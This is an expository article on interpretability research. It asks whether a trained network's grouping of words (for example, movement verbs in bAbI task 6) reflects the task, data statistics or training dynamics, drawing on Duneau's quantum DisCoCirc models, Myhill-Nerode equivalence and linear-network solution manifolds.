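# Whether a Network's Word Groups Reflect Its Task or Accidents of Data and Training

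## What does it mean for a network to treat two words as equivalent?

A neural network that processes text encodes each word as numbers, which are set by training. Words that do the same job in the network's task, such as "went" and "journeyed" in stories about where people are, often end up with similar numbers. Such a group may reflect something the network has learned about its task, which is how researchers who study the insides of networks tend to interpret it. But the group could also have formed only because the two words occur in similar sentences, or because of the numbers' starting values and how training happened to change them.

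*Towards AI-Complete Question Answering* (Weston, Bordes and colleagues, 2015) introduced bAbI, a set of 20 question-answering tasks generated by a program that simulates people moving about and handling objects. Task 6 asks yes-or-no questions about where somebody is. A story might read: "Clara travelled to the office. Bill went to the kitchen. Bill grabbed the football. Clara journeyed to the garden." The question is "Is Bill in the kitchen?" and the answer is yes.

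In *Towards a Comparative Framework for Compositional AI Models*, Duneau (2025) trained models that have a separate component for each word. The training used the extended version of a question-answering task, in which people in the stories pick up and discard objects, such as a football, but no question depends on these actions. One of the models grouped many of the words, though not all, as the task would suggest.

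### Representations, training and similarity

A word's representation is whatever the trained network uses to encode the word. In the simplest case this is a vector, a list of numbers such as (0.2, −1.3, 0.7). It can also be a matrix or a circuit. In Duneau's quantum models, "Bill" is a state and "went" is a small adjustable circuit that acts on that state. The network combines the word representations into a representation of the whole text, and a last stage, the readout, turns that into an answer.

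Training usually starts from random values. The network answers examples for which the correct answer is available, a loss function L measures the error, and gradient descent shifts each adjustable number θ slightly in the direction that lowers the loss:

θ ← θ − η ∂L/∂θ

Here η is the step size. After many thousands of steps, the errors are small if training goes well. In a network with one vector per word, a story that doesn't contain "journeyed" doesn't change the vector for "journeyed". The vector's final position therefore depends on its starting position, the stories that contained the word, and the state of the rest of the network when those stories were used. Nothing in the procedure compares "journeyed" with "went", so if their vectors move closer together, that is a by-product of reducing the error.

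A common way to compare two vectors u and v is the cosine of the angle between them, u·v / (‖u‖‖v‖). It is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are orthogonal (at right angles). "Overlap" is the general name for a similarity score with these two reference values, and it applies to circuits as well as to vectors. Other measures can disagree with the cosine, so calling two words "encoded alike" means little without naming the measure. For example, the vectors (1, 0) and (3, 0) have a cosine of 1 but lie a distance of 2 apart. *Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems* (2025) reports that commonly used measures often give conflicting pictures of whether two systems' representations correspond.

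### Three kinds of equivalence

Two words are **task-equivalent** if swapping them never changes the correct answer to any input the task allows. This depends only on the task. They are **functionally equivalent** for a particular model if swapping them never changes the model's answer. They are **representationally equivalent** if the model encodes them identically, or nearly so, under a stated measure.

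Task equivalence and functional equivalence can differ when a model makes mistakes. If a model answers "no" to every input, all words are functionally equivalent, even words the task distinguishes, such as "Bill" and "Clara". A model that saw "journeyed" too rarely in training may make errors on it but not on "went", in which case the two words are task-equivalent but not functionally equivalent. The two relations are the same for a model that is right on every allowed input.

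A network can treat two words identically even when it represents them differently. Suppose it encodes "went" as (1, 0) and "journeyed" as (1, 5), and the rest of the network uses only the first number. Swapping one word for the other in a story never changes the network's answer, although the cosine between the vectors is only about 0.2. In *Not all solutions are created equal*, Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025) create the same situation in working networks by adding nuisance neurons, which are hidden units with arbitrary incoming weights and outgoing weights of zero. They also altered a handwritten-digit classifier so that its hidden activity on 1,024 training images formed a picture of two elephants, without changing its predicted label for any image in the training set.

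Suppose the network encodes "kitchen" as (1, 0.01) and "office" as (1, −0.01). The cosine is 0.9998, and most people would call the two words representationally equivalent. But if the readout depends on the sign of the second number, the network still gives opposite answers for them. This could not happen if the encodings were identical everywhere the network uses the words, because the later stages would receive the same inputs. If the encodings are only nearly identical, ruling it out also requires an assumption about how much the later stages can magnify a small difference.

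Almudévar and Ortega (2026), in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, restore one of the two implications by defining similarity through information instead of geometry. They count two representations as similar if each holds exactly the same information about the input. Such representations are equally good for every task whose answer the input determines, provided the readout can extract all of that information. The converse still fails, since two representations can serve a task equally well even if one keeps details that the other discards. Like the elephant example, their theorem concerns two encodings of the same inputs, whereas "went" and "journeyed" are represented in one network and share its readout. Two such words can also serve a task equally well while differing in the details they keep, but the theorem's guarantee does not automatically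 apply to them, because a real readout may be sensitive to the form in which information arrives.

### Equivalence in every context

Task equivalence has a compact formal statement. Write A(s) for the correct answer to an input s, which consists of a story and its question. A context is a pair (u, v), the text before a gap and the text after it. Then

w ~ w′ if and only if A(u w v) = A(u w′ v) for every context (u, v).

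Among words that fit the same gaps, this relation divides the vocabulary into equivalence classes, sets whose members are all equivalent to one another. The condition is demanding because it must hold in every context. Replacing Bill with Clara in "Bill grabbed the football" would change no answers, but the same swap in "Bill went to the kitchen" would, and that one context is enough to put the two names in different classes.

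The definition comes from automata theory, the study of simple abstract machines that read symbols one at a time. In 1957, John Myhill and Anil Nerode treated a language as a set of accepted strings. Under the Myhill-Nerode relation, two beginnings of a string are equivalent if no continuation would get one accepted and the other rejected. The Myhill-Nerode theorem states that a machine with finitely many states can recognise the language exactly when there are finitely many classes of equivalent beginnings, and that the smallest such machine has one state per class.

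In Task 6, two story beginnings that each stop at the end of a sentence are equivalent precisely when they leave every person in the same place. Duneau's vocabulary has eight people and eight places. Each person is either in one of those places or hasn't moved yet, so there are 9⁸ equivalence classes, or about 43 million. The classes don't distinguish which verb moved a person or who has the football.

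Swapping a word in the middle of a story requires the two-sided form of the relation. *Relative Prime Factorization and Finite-State Presentations under Fixed Finite-Monoid Observation* (2026) defines x and y as congruent if, for every context (u, v), u x v belongs to the language exactly when u y v does. If the language is the set of inputs whose answer is "yes", this is the definition of task equivalence above. Duneau instead assumes a function g that computes the correct answer piece by piece from the parts of a text, and calls two fragments synonyms if g assigns them the same value. Synonyms are always task-equivalent, but the reverse holds only if g makes no distinctions beyond those needed to determine the answers.

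The same ideas can be used to test trained models. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) checks whether a model allows the same continuations after two histories that lead to the same state, and whether it finds the continuations that distinguish two histories that lead to different states. One of its examples shows why short contexts can mislead. Players take turns dropping disks into seven columns, each 1,000 disks high, until the board is full. A program that picks a column at random has no information about the board, yet its move is legal in more than 99% of positions. The difference between two boards may only show when a column fills up, possibly hundreds of moves later. Similarly, two-sentence stories may be too short to reveal a difference between two words.

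### The classes that task 6 requires

The correct answer in task 6 is "yes" if the person's most recent movement sentence names the place in the question, and "no" otherwise. This rule ignores some differences between words, and words that differ only in those ways belong to the same class.

The task does not distinguish one movement verb from another, so all of them form one class. That class includes "went back", which in English implies an earlier visit, because the generator also uses it when there was none. In the sample story that Weston and colleagues print for this task, John goes "back" to a hallway where he has not been before.

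The rule does not involve objects or what people do with them, so all object verbs form one class and all objects form another. "Grabbed" and "dropped" are opposites in English but equivalent in task 6, because Bill is in the kitchen whether he grabbed the football or dropped it.

In the simulator of Weston and colleagues, nobody can drop what they do not have or get what they already have, so at most one of "Bill grabbed the football" and "Bill dropped the football" is possible at any point in a story. If only the simulator's own stories count as allowed inputs, the two verbs can never be compared in the same context, and they come out equivalent by default. It is more useful to let the task cover every grammatical story, including physically impossible ones, and to apply the rule to all of them. "Grabbed" and "dropped" are then equivalent for a substantive reason. The comparison also has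 to stay within one grammatical type, because "went" and "grabbed" never fit the same gap and would otherwise be equivalent by default too.

Names of people behave differently. Changing the second sentence of the opening story to "Clara went to the kitchen" changes the answer to "no", so Bill and Clara are not equivalent, and a network that encoded them identically could not do the task. But swapping the two names throughout the story and the question leaves the answer unchanged. The same is true for every permutation π of the names, so A(π(s)) = A(s).

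This is symmetry of roles, which is weaker than equivalence. Equivalence requires the answer to stay the same when a word is changed in only one spot, whereas symmetry requires this only when the change is made everywhere at once. Equivalent words are always symmetric, since one can make the change everywhere by making it in one spot after another. Symmetric words need not be equivalent, as the words for people and places show. A network can satisfy the symmetry perfectly while its representations of the eight people are arbitrarily far apart, for instance as eight vectors at right angles to each other.

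| Words in Duneau's version | Can changing one occurrence alter the answer? | Can exchanging two of them throughout alter it? |
|---|---|---|
| moved, went, travelled, journeyed | No | No |
| grabbed, took, got, picked up, dropped, left, discarded, put down | No | No |
| apple, football, milk, slippers | No | No |
| Andrew, Bill, Clara, Denise, Eric, Fred, Gillian, Heidi | Yes | No |
| kitchen, office, hallway, bedroom, garden, bathroom, cinema, park | Yes | No |

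In the first three rows, the task requires only equal answers. A network can give them with one vector per class or with several, as the example of (1, 0) and (1, 5) shows.

### Three candidate causes

When a trained network does encode "went" and "journeyed" alike, there are three candidate explanations.

A network may treat two words as equivalent because they call for the same answers in its task, and training rewarded it for handling them the same way. If so, the network should still group the words when how often they appear and what surrounds them change, as long as the correct answers stay the same.

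A network may instead group words because of **incidental statistics**, which are regularities of the training data, such as word frequency or co-occurrence, that do not determine the correct answer. Such a group should weaken or shift when the data change, even if the task stays the same.

The remaining candidate is **training dynamics**, meaning the random starting values and the path that gradient descent takes from them. A group that arises this way might not appear in a second run on the same data. In *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks*, van Rossem and Saxe (2025) found evidence that dynamics matter by training networks to report whether a sequence of zeros and ones contains an odd number of ones. They explain merging as a quick way to correct an output. If one of two nearby representations already yields the right output, and the other should yield the same one, moving the second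 towards the first corrects it. In their theory, two sequences can merge only if their correct outputs agree after every continuation in the training data, which is the Myhill-Nerode condition again. But many pairs that satisfied this condition never merged, and whether any merging happened depended on the scale of the initial weights and the amount of data.

These causes are hard to separate because they often produce the same groups, and the way bAbI's text is generated nearly guarantees that they will. The simulator of Weston and colleagues first produces a bare command such as "get", then replaces it with a verb from a fixed list: "picked up", "got", "grabbed" or "took". Verbs from one list are therefore interchangeable for the task. If the program picks among them evenly, they also have the same frequency and the same neighbours, apart from chance. Because they occur in the same kinds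 of sentence, gradient descent pushes their representations in much the same directions. We would expect any of the three causes to place such verbs, like "went" and "journeyed", close together in a trained network, so finding them there does little to show which cause is responsible.

Other words in the same stories are more informative. Bill and Clara have practically identical statistics, so a method that only counted neighbouring words would group them together, but the task requires the network to distinguish them. The task puts "grabbed" and "dropped" in one class, but their statistics differ. In the simulator, a person has to get an object before dropping it, so "drop" verbs come later in a story and cannot outnumber "get" verbs. Duneau notes that "drop" verbs were sparse in her data. These differences could lead a network to separate the two verbs even though the task gives it no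 reason to.

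## What did a model trained on simple stories learn about its verbs and objects?

In the one model that Duneau examined word by word, Bill and Clara had almost the same representation, while most of the object verbs had very different ones. This seems to fit the statistics of the words better than the task, though the result depends heavily on how the model's parts fit together and on how one measures similarity between them.

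### From a story to a circuit

The model belongs to DisCoCirc ("distributional compositional circuits"), Bob Coecke's framework for representing a text as a circuit. These circuits are string diagrams, a notation that Waseem (2024) describes in *String Diagrams for Quantum Foundations, Computing and Natural Language Processing*. Wires stand for systems, and boxes stand for processes that change them. In DisCoCirc, each noun in a story has its own wire, and each verb is a box on the wires of the nouns it involves. Each new sentence adds boxes below the earlier ones. Waseem also shows that, for a restricted fragment of English and Urdu, texts in the two languages have the same circuits once the individual boxes are translated. The layout therefore depends on who does what to what, and much less on word order.

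The opening story has six nouns (Clara, the office, Bill, the kitchen, the football and the garden), so its circuit has six wires. "Bill grabbed the football" becomes a "grabbed" box across Bill's wire and the football's. "Bill went to the kitchen" is more complicated because "to" is a frame, meaning a box with a hole in it for another box. Duneau replaces each frame with ordinary boxes before and after the hole. The sentence becomes a first "to" box on Bill and the kitchen, a "went" box on Bill alone, and a second "to" box on Bill and the kitchen. "Moved", "travelled" and "journeyed" work like "went".

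Grammar fixes this layout. Training adjusts only the contents of the boxes and the starting states of the nouns, and each "went" uses the same numbers in all the stories.

In the quantum version, each noun's wire carries one qubit. The state of a qubit is

α|0⟩ + β|1⟩, with |α|² + |β|² = 1,

where |0⟩ and |1⟩ are two reference states. A measurement in the computational basis gives the result 0 with probability |α|² and the result 1 with probability |β|². A box is a reversible operation on such states, which one can write as a unitary matrix. The box for a verb like "went" has three adjustable angles, enough to produce any reversible operation on one qubit. Boxes that span two wires have three layers of adjustable rotations and of operations that link the qubits. Duneau computed the circuits exactly on a conventional server, so hardware noise played no part in her results. She also trained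 neural versions, in which each wire carries a list of numbers instead of a qubit, but the model she interpreted was a quantum one.

To answer a question, the model compares the story with two assertions. In an example from the talk slides *Compositionality in NLP* (Duneau, 2024), the assertions for "Is Bill in the kitchen?" are "Bill is in the kitchen" and "Bill is not in the kitchen". Each assertion has its own circuit, which the model runs in reverse on the wires of Bill and the kitchen at the end of the story, discarding all the other wires. This turns the assertion into a test that the story passes with some probability. The model chooses the assertion whose test the story is more likely to pass, which is the one with the larger overlap with the story.

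This circuit meets some of the requirements of task 6 before any training. In the opening story, the wires of Clara, the office and the garden never meet those of Bill and the kitchen, and are discarded at the end, so Clara's movements cannot affect the answer, whatever numbers the boxes contain. The football's wire does meet Bill's, in the "grabbed" box, so training has to produce a "grabbed" box that leaves the answer alone. Training also has to deal with any second person who visits the kitchen, because that person's wire meets the kitchen's.

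Evidence from another task suggests that the layout contributes a lot. Abbaszadeh, Moumou and colleagues (2026), in *A Quantum Machine Learning Approach to Content-Based Media Recommendation*, used the same framework to judge whether the synopses of two BBC programmes were similar. Their circuits were right on about 91% of the test pairs. A version that kept the words but ignored the structure of the text averaged about 67%, and always giving the more common answer would have scored 53%.

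### Measuring whether two boxes are alike

For two states φ and ψ, the overlap is |⟨φ|ψ⟩|², the probability that a system in one state passes a test for the other. Boxes are operations, so Duneau first converts them into states. One way to picture the conversion is to prepare two systems in a maximally entangled state and apply the box to one of them. The resulting joint state records everything the box does, and one can compare two such states in the usual way. For boxes with unitary matrices U and V, this gives

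overlap(U, V) = |Tr(U†V)|² / d²

Here U† is the operation that undoes U, Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries, and d is the number of rows (2 for a box on one wire, 4 for a box on two).

A low value doesn't necessarily mean that two boxes lead to different answers. For example, the identity I does nothing, while the Z gate leaves |0⟩ alone and reverses the sign of |1⟩. Their matrices have diagonals (1, 1) and (1, −1), with zeros elsewhere. The trace of I†Z is 1 − 1 = 0, so their overlap is 0, the lowest possible value.

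The identity leaves the state 0.6|0⟩ + 0.8|1⟩ unchanged, and Z turns it into 0.6|0⟩ − 0.8|1⟩. In both cases, a measurement in the computational basis gives 0 with probability 0.36 and 1 with probability 0.64, because squaring removes the sign. The two boxes also give matching probabilities for every other starting state. If only such a measurement follows, they are functionally equivalent, even though they are as far apart as two boxes can be.

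Duneau therefore also uses a question-relative overlap, which she calls assertion-relative. She attaches an assertion to the end of each of the two pieces of circuit and discards any extra wires. What is left in each case is a test on the initial states of the nouns, and she compares the two tests instead of the two boxes. If a is the state that the assertion tests for and there are no wires to discard, the formula is

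overlap relative to a = |⟨a|UV†|a⟩|²

For I and Z this is 1 if a is |0⟩ or |1⟩, but 0 if a is an equal combination of the two, so two boxes can match relative to one question and differ relative to another.

Later sentences also affect whether two boxes can be told apart. Suppose that another box, the Hadamard gate, comes between the boxes above and the measurement. It sends |0⟩ to (|0⟩ + |1⟩)/√2 and |1⟩ to (|0⟩ − |1⟩)/√2. The state that went through the identity now gives 0 with probability 0.98, and the one that went through Z gives 0 with probability 0.02, although the measurement didn't distinguish them without the gate. Task equivalence covers every context, so question-relative overlap in a one-sentence story is not enough to establish it.

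Discarding wires generally leaves a mixed state, which is a statistical mixture of ordinary states, and the overlap can be extended to mixed states in more than one way. Abbaszadeh and colleagues use the Uhlmann fidelity. *Diagram-to-Circuit QNLP for Financial Sentiment Analysis* (2025) uses tr(ρσ) / √(tr(ρ²) tr(σ²)), where ρ and σ are the matrices that describe the two states. For the state |0⟩ and an even mixture of |0⟩ and |1⟩, the fidelity is 0.5 and the second measure is about 0.71. Duneau states only that she rescaled the overlaps of mixed states so that the maximum remains 1, so an intermediate value such as 0.5 in her results is best read roughly, as well short of 1.

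### The groups that formed

The nouns gave the clearest result. The eight people had roughly the same state as one another, as did the eight places, but each of the four objects had a distinct state. Duneau finds this unsurprising because the task constrains the objects very little.

The movement verbs fell into two nearly orthogonal groups, although they form one class in the task. The larger group acted roughly as the identity. Duneau does not say which verbs belong to which group. If the count covers only "moved", "went", "travelled" and "journeyed", the split must be three to one, since one group is larger. But she plotted the identity next to the verbs for reference, and if she counted it as a member, the verbs may have split two and two. Her vocabulary list puts "moved" and "went" under one grammatical label and "travelled" and "journeyed" under another, and in the sample stories she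 prints, only the first two combine with "back". This difference in usage is one possible statistical cause of the split.

An operation on one qubit rotates a sphere by some angle θ, and its overlap with the identity is cos²(θ/2). This overlap is zero only when the rotation is a half-turn, as it is for Z. Since the larger group is close to the identity and the smaller group is nearly orthogonal to the larger one, the verbs in the smaller group must be close to half-turns.

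Even if "went" does nothing, the sentence still changes Bill and the kitchen, because each of these verbs comes with "to", which has its own boxes before and after the verb. Plausibly, training may have encoded most of the movement in "to", which all movement sentences share, so that adjusting the verbs would have made little difference. In that case, the half-turns could be a difference that doesn't affect the answer, like the difference between I and Z. In support of this, Duneau tested short stories with a representative of each group and describes the model's behaviour as similar across the movement verbs. However, she never mixed verbs from the two groups in one story and doesn't give the question-relative overlap between the groups, so we don't know whether replacing "journeyed" with "went" would change the model's answer.

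An operation that is nearly the identity can still have a large effect over a long story, because small deviations can add up. Duneau, Bruhn and colleagues (2024) saw this happen in *Scalable and interpretable quantum natural language processing*, which trained earlier DisCoCirc models on stories about people walking in different directions. In one model, "turns around" was almost exactly a half-turn. Thirty half-turns should cancel out, but applying the learned box thirty times resembled applying it once.

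How similar the object verbs looked depended on the measure. Compared directly, almost all of them had small overlaps with each other. Small overlaps are also what one would expect if training had barely constrained the verbs, since two random boxes on two wires have an average overlap of only 1/16. Relative to the question, all the "grab" verbs were very similar, while the "drop" verbs varied more, possibly because they were rarer in the data. The objects "football" and "milk" also had distinct states, but Duneau found that the difference was no longer evident once she attached the assertions.

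From the direct comparison, one would conclude that the model had not grouped the object verbs at all, but from the question-relative comparison, one would conclude that it had grouped about half of them. The second conclusion is more relevant to what the model does with the verbs, but it is specific to the questions and short stories used.

### How people can share a state and still be told apart

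Task 6 requires the model to tell Bill and Clara apart, but their states don't have to differ for that. DisCoCirc encodes a noun as a state and a wire. "Bill went to the kitchen" acts only on Bill's wire, so even if the two qubits were in the same state before the sentence, they can be in different states after it. The question "Is Bill in the kitchen?" then attaches to Bill's wire, which identifies the right person without a special "Bill" state.

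If all people start in exactly the same state, the model has the advantage that swapping the names Bill and Clara throughout a story and its question cannot change the answer, because the circuit stays the same except that two wires are relabelled. Task 6 has this symmetry, A(π(s)) = A(s). With eight different starting states, the model would have to learn it for each pair of names.

The cluster of people is compatible with the task, and names with practically identical statistics would also be expected to cluster. The cluster is not evidence that the model confused Bill with Clara. The model did confuse people to some extent, but the evidence for that comes from its behaviour on whole stories.

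### Tests on very short stories

Duneau next compared small pieces of story, mostly in pairs. In all of them the question is whether Andrew is in the park.

She began with the simplest cases. After "Andrew moves to the park", the model gave almost the highest possible score to "Andrew is in the park". When the story had no sentences, the score was equally strong in the other direction. No story in the data introduces a person who does nothing, so the model had correctly extended its rule to a new situation. When Andrew only handled an object, the score again favoured "not in the park", though by a smaller margin for the "drop" verbs.

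Comparing pairs of stories gave a more mixed result. In the table, two stories are interchangeable if the task gives the same answer for both and would still do so whatever sentences followed.

| Stories compared | Interchangeable for the task? | Overlap relative to the question |
|---|---|---|
| Andrew moves to the park / nothing happens | No | Very small |
| Andrew moves to the park / Andrew moves to the kitchen | No | Close to 0 |
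| Andrew moves to the park / Clara moves to the park | No | 0 for "is not in", large for "is in" |
| Andrew visits the park, then the kitchen / the kitchen, then the park | No | Fairly high |
| Andrew visits the kitchen, then the park / only the park | Yes | Roughly 0.5 |
| Andrew enters the park before Clara / after Clara | Yes | Low |
| Andrew and then Clara enter the park / only Andrew does | Yes | Around 0.5 |
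| Andrew handles an object, then moves to the park / only moves | Yes | High for "grab" verbs, lower for "drop" verbs, especially "put down" |
| Andrew moves to the park, then handles an object / the reverse | Yes | Much the same pattern |

The model distinguished between the places Andrew might go and mostly ignored what he picked up. It handled the order of visits badly, treating "park, then kitchen" and "kitchen, then park" as fairly similar even though task 6 depends only on where a person went last.

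The model also had trouble forgetting earlier places, which Duneau attributes to the unitary boxes. These operations are reversible, so they never send two different states to the same state and can't erase where Andrew was before. They can at most move the information about his visit to the kitchen onto a wire that the circuit later discards. A neural version would not have this restriction, because an ordinary neural layer can map many inputs to one output.

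These overlaps don't show whether the model answered correctly, because the answer depends only on which assertion scores higher. If the two assertions score 0.9 and 0.1 for one story and 0.6 and 0.4 for another, the stories differ inside the model but get the same answer. In the comparison between Andrew and Clara, Duneau points out that a change in one of the two scores may be enough to change the answer, so the large overlap for "is in" does not prove that the model ignores who moved. She did not check whether the scores changed in the right direction.

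### "Is somebody in the park?"

Duneau concludes that the model learned to answer something close to "Is somebody in the park?" instead of "Is Andrew in the park?". Her 2024 slides already make the same substitution.

The main support comes from the model's errors on full stories, which were sorted by the number of sentences that mention the place in the question. The model tended to answer wrongly when another person was in that place, and its most common mistake was to answer "yes". For example, after "Clara went to the kitchen. Bill went to the garden", such a model would answer "yes" when asked whether Bill is in the kitchen.

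The short-story tests fit this conclusion only in part. If the model followed the "somebody" rule exactly, it would make no difference whether Andrew or Clara entered the park, or who entered first. The measured overlaps were 0 or low in several of these cases, so the person did make some difference. Her count of sentences also includes visits by people who have since left. The model handled the order of visits poorly, so "Has somebody been to the park?" might describe it about as well.

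The circuit's structure makes such a rule easy to learn. Anyone who moves to the park changes the park's qubit, and the answer to the question depends on both that qubit and Andrew's. A model that relied mainly on the park's qubit would detect that someone had moved to the park, but not who.

A rough calculation shows how well this can work. Suppose that each of k other people is in a random one of the eight rooms. The chance that at least one of them is in the room in question is

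1 − (7/8)^k

This is 12.5% with one other person and about 49% with five. The "somebody" rule is always right when the correct answer is "yes", and it is wrong in exactly these cases when the correct answer is "no". The data here has equal numbers of both answers, so the rule would be right about 94% of the time with one other person and about 76% with five. The real stories were not generated in quite this way, but the calculation shows why a model might learn the rule from short stories and then fail on long ones. Duneau explains the drop in accuracy the same way, since longer stories tend to have more sentences about the place and the person in question.

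The earlier work on walking directions, in which a model judged whether two people were going the same way, had a similar outcome. Duneau and colleagues found that a model trained on four directions had in effect merged north with west and south with east. One qubit per person has too little room for four directions, and the merger caused few errors because few stories ended with the two people walking at right angles to each other. When the researchers added a left or right turn at the end of the stories, which made right angles common, accuracy fell.

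Movement verbs are interchangeable and object verbs are irrelevant under both the intended rule and the "somebody" rule. A model could therefore group its verbs exactly as task 6 suggests and still be answering a different question. The rules differ in how they treat people's names. If the question is "Has somebody been to the park?", changing Bill to Clara in one sentence never affects the answer, so the names would be fully equivalent. The cluster of people could then partly reflect the cruder rule, in addition to the symmetry that the separate wires make possible.

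### Accuracy, and the test with swapped synonyms

Duneau trained separate models for several tests of generalisation. The interpreted model comes from the productivity test, in which the training stories are short and the test stories are longer. For substitutivity, the test stories contain more synonym replacements than the training stories. For systematicity, they combine people and places in ways that the training stories did not. She summarises each result in a compositionality score. If A is the accuracy on the training stories and B the accuracy on the test stories, then

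score = (1 − 2 × max(0, A − B)) × A

A score near 0.5 can come from a model that is well above chance but much less accurate on the test stories than on the training stories. For example, a model with 95% accuracy on the training stories and 73% on the test stories would score (1 − 0.44) × 0.95, or about 0.53. A model that guesses at random would score 0.5, because it does equally badly on both.

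The quantum and neural models did about equally well on productivity (about 0.52) and substitutivity (about 0.65). Training accuracy was about 0.90 to 0.97 and test accuracy about 0.7 to 0.8. On systematicity, the quantum models scored above 0.6 and the neural models at most 0.5.

The substitutivity test comes closest to measuring whether a model treats synonyms as functionally equivalent. For each of 500 story structures, Duneau wrote a base version with one fixed verb per class and four versions that replaced varying numbers of those verbs with synonyms. Accuracy fell as the number of synonyms grew. But longer stories have more verbs to replace, so the drop may be due more to length than to the synonyms. Duneau suspects this too, especially for the quantum models.

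Two things make it hard to use this result to interpret the verb groups. First, the models in the substitutivity test are not the model whose boxes she compared. They had their own training data and may have grouped their verbs differently. Second, she examined the words of only one model. She retrained the same architecture on five different splits of the productivity data, but does not report whether the two groups of movement verbs appeared again. Across those splits, the scores of the quantum models trained without a curriculum (a schedule that introduces harder stories gradually) varied more than those of any other type.

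The other obstacle is that the test compares accuracies, and two sets of stories can have the same accuracy even if individual answers change. If swapping "went" for "journeyed" corrects ten answers and spoils ten others, accuracy stays the same even though the model distinguishes the verbs. Testing whether the two verb groups are functionally equivalent would require swapping verbs between them in the interpreted model's own stories and counting how many answers change.

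## Which groupings does a task require, and which does it leave open?

Duneau's model split its movement verbs into two groups and scattered its object verbs, perhaps without affecting its answers. Braun and colleagues worked out how much freedom a task leaves in grouping words, using a network simple enough to solve exactly. In their network, the task requires two words to have different representations if they need different outputs, but it never requires two words to share a representation. When a network does merge synonyms, the need for correct answers can't be the reason, and the main candidate is a tendency towards small weights.

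### Three words in a linear network

The network has two layers of weights and nothing else. The first layer, W₁, turns an input x into a hidden vector h = W₁x, and the second layer, W₂, is the readout that turns h into the output:

ŷ = W₂W₁x

Suppose the network should output 1 for "moved" and "went" and 0 for "grabbed". The inputs are one-hot, so each word has a 1 in its own position and zeros elsewhere. "Moved" is (1, 0, 0), "went" is (0, 1, 0) and "grabbed" is (0, 0, 1). As inputs, "moved" is no closer to "went" than to "grabbed". The hidden vector of each word is one column of W₁.

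With two hidden units, one exact solution puts "moved" at (1, 0), "went" at (0, 1) and "grabbed" at (0, 0). The readout is (1, 1), so it adds each word's two coordinates and gets 1, 1 and 0. The vectors for the synonyms "moved" and "went" have a cosine of 0.

Another exact solution has "moved" at (1, 0), "went" at (1, 0.1), "grabbed" again at (0, 0), and the readout (1, 0). The synonyms now have a cosine similarity of 0.995. The two networks give the same output for every possible input, yet only the second appears to have grouped the synonyms. Multiplying W₁ by an invertible matrix T and replacing the readout W₂ with W₂T⁻¹ turns the first network into the second without changing the output, because (W₂T⁻¹)(TW₁) = W₂W₁. Every invertible T gives another solution, so there are infinitely many.

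The **solution manifold** is the set of all weights that reach the lowest possible training error. For squared error, these are the weights that satisfy

W₂W₁Σₓₓ = Σᵧₓ

where Σₓₓ is the average product of the inputs with themselves and Σᵧₓ the average product of the target outputs with the inputs. In the example this reduces to W₂W₁ = (1, 1, 0), a condition on the product of the two layers that leaves each layer largely free.

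The condition does require different hidden vectors for "moved" and "grabbed". Their outputs differ by 1, so the distance between their hidden vectors must be at least 1/‖w‖, where w is the readout vector. A larger ‖w‖ lowers this bound, so the task sets no fixed minimum distance. "Moved" and "went" must have equal outputs, which happens if their hidden vectors are identical or if the difference between them is perpendicular to w.

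### The freedom to separate synonyms

An invertible matrix can stretch or shrink the gap between two words, but it cannot close the gap or separate words that share a vector. Braun and colleagues divide the possible input directions into three kinds to describe the whole manifold. Relevant directions affect the target output. Irrelevant directions occur in the training data but don't affect the target output, and unobserved directions never occur in the data.

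The relevant direction in the example is (1, 1, 0), which is what "moved" and "went" have in common. The two irrelevant directions are (0, 0, 1), which is "grabbed" itself, and (1, −1, 0), which is "moved" minus "went". The difference between two synonyms is therefore an irrelevant direction, just like a word that adds nothing to the output. An unobserved direction would exist only if the vocabulary included another word that never appeared in the training data.

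With these directions, the general solution for the first layer is

W₁ = Q√S Vᵀ + Γ₁Pᵢ + Γ₂Pᵤ

The first term handles the relevant part of the input. The training data determine V, which contains the relevant directions, and S, which contains their strengths. Q places these directions in the hidden space and can be any matrix that keeps them independent. In the second term, Pᵢ extracts the irrelevant part of the input, and Γ₁ can map it almost anywhere in the hidden space. In the third term, Pᵤ extracts the unobserved part, and Γ₂ can map it anywhere.

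For the three words, the formula comes down to this:

- "moved" = c + d
- "went" = c − d
- "grabbed" = g

The shared vector c comes from the first term, and d and g come from the second. In the first solution above, c is (½, ½), d is (½, −½) and g is zero. Merging the synonyms means setting d to zero.

The readout has to give 1 for c and 0 for both d and g. This is possible unless c is a combination of d and g. The readout can even correct for a d that points partly along c, and the general solution for W₂ includes a separate term for such corrections. For example, if c = (1, 0) and d = (0.5, 1), then "moved" is at (1.5, 1) and "went" is at (0.5, −1). The readout (1, 0) would give 1.5 and 0.5, but (1, −0.5) gives 1 for both. The network still makes no errors, even though the synonyms have a slightly negative cosine of about −0.12.

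The vector for "grabbed" can also change without affecting any output. In the first solution, where the readout is (1, 1), it could move from (0, 0) to (1, −1). Its cosine with "moved" would then be 0.71, while the cosine between "moved" and "went" is 0. Grouping these words by cosine would therefore put "moved" with "grabbed", even though "grabbed" is the only one that needs a different output.

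### Solutions with small weights

The solutions differ in the size of their weights. In the first, the squares of all the weights add up to 4, and no rescaling can reduce this total while the synonyms stay at right angles. One solution that merges the synonyms puts "moved" and "went" at (0.84, 0) and "grabbed" at (0, 0), with the readout (1.19, 0). Its total is 0.71 + 0.71 + 1.41, or about 2.83, which is the minimum for this task.

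Merging gives a smaller total squared norm because, for a fixed readout w, the shortest hidden vector that gives the output y is yw/‖w‖². This vector depends on the word only through its target, so words with the same target get the same vector, and "grabbed", with a target of 0, gets the zero vector. The total is then 2/‖w‖² + ‖w‖², which is smallest when ‖w‖² = √2. The calculation doesn't involve word frequency, so a rare synonym would get the same vector as a common one, provided the network fits both exactly.

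Braun and colleagues distinguish four types of solution by what each minimises besides the training error. They compare these types using the similarity matrix, which lists the dot product of the hidden vectors for every pair of inputs.

| Type of solution | What it also minimises | Do the data fix the similarity matrix? |
|---|---|---|
| General | Nothing | No |
| Least-squares | The size of the product W₂W₁ | No |
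| Minimum representation-norm | The hidden vectors of the training inputs, plus the readout | Yes |
| Minimum weight-norm | All the weights in both layers | Yes |

The first two types are "task-agnostic" in their terminology, and the last two are "task-specific". The whole hidden space of a task-specific solution can still be rotated or reflected, but this leaves all dot products unchanged. The formulas for the task-specific types also imply that the output for a training input determines its hidden vector. If two words in the example have the same output, they must have the same hidden vector, so functional equivalence implies representational equivalence. This implication fails elsewhere on the manifold.

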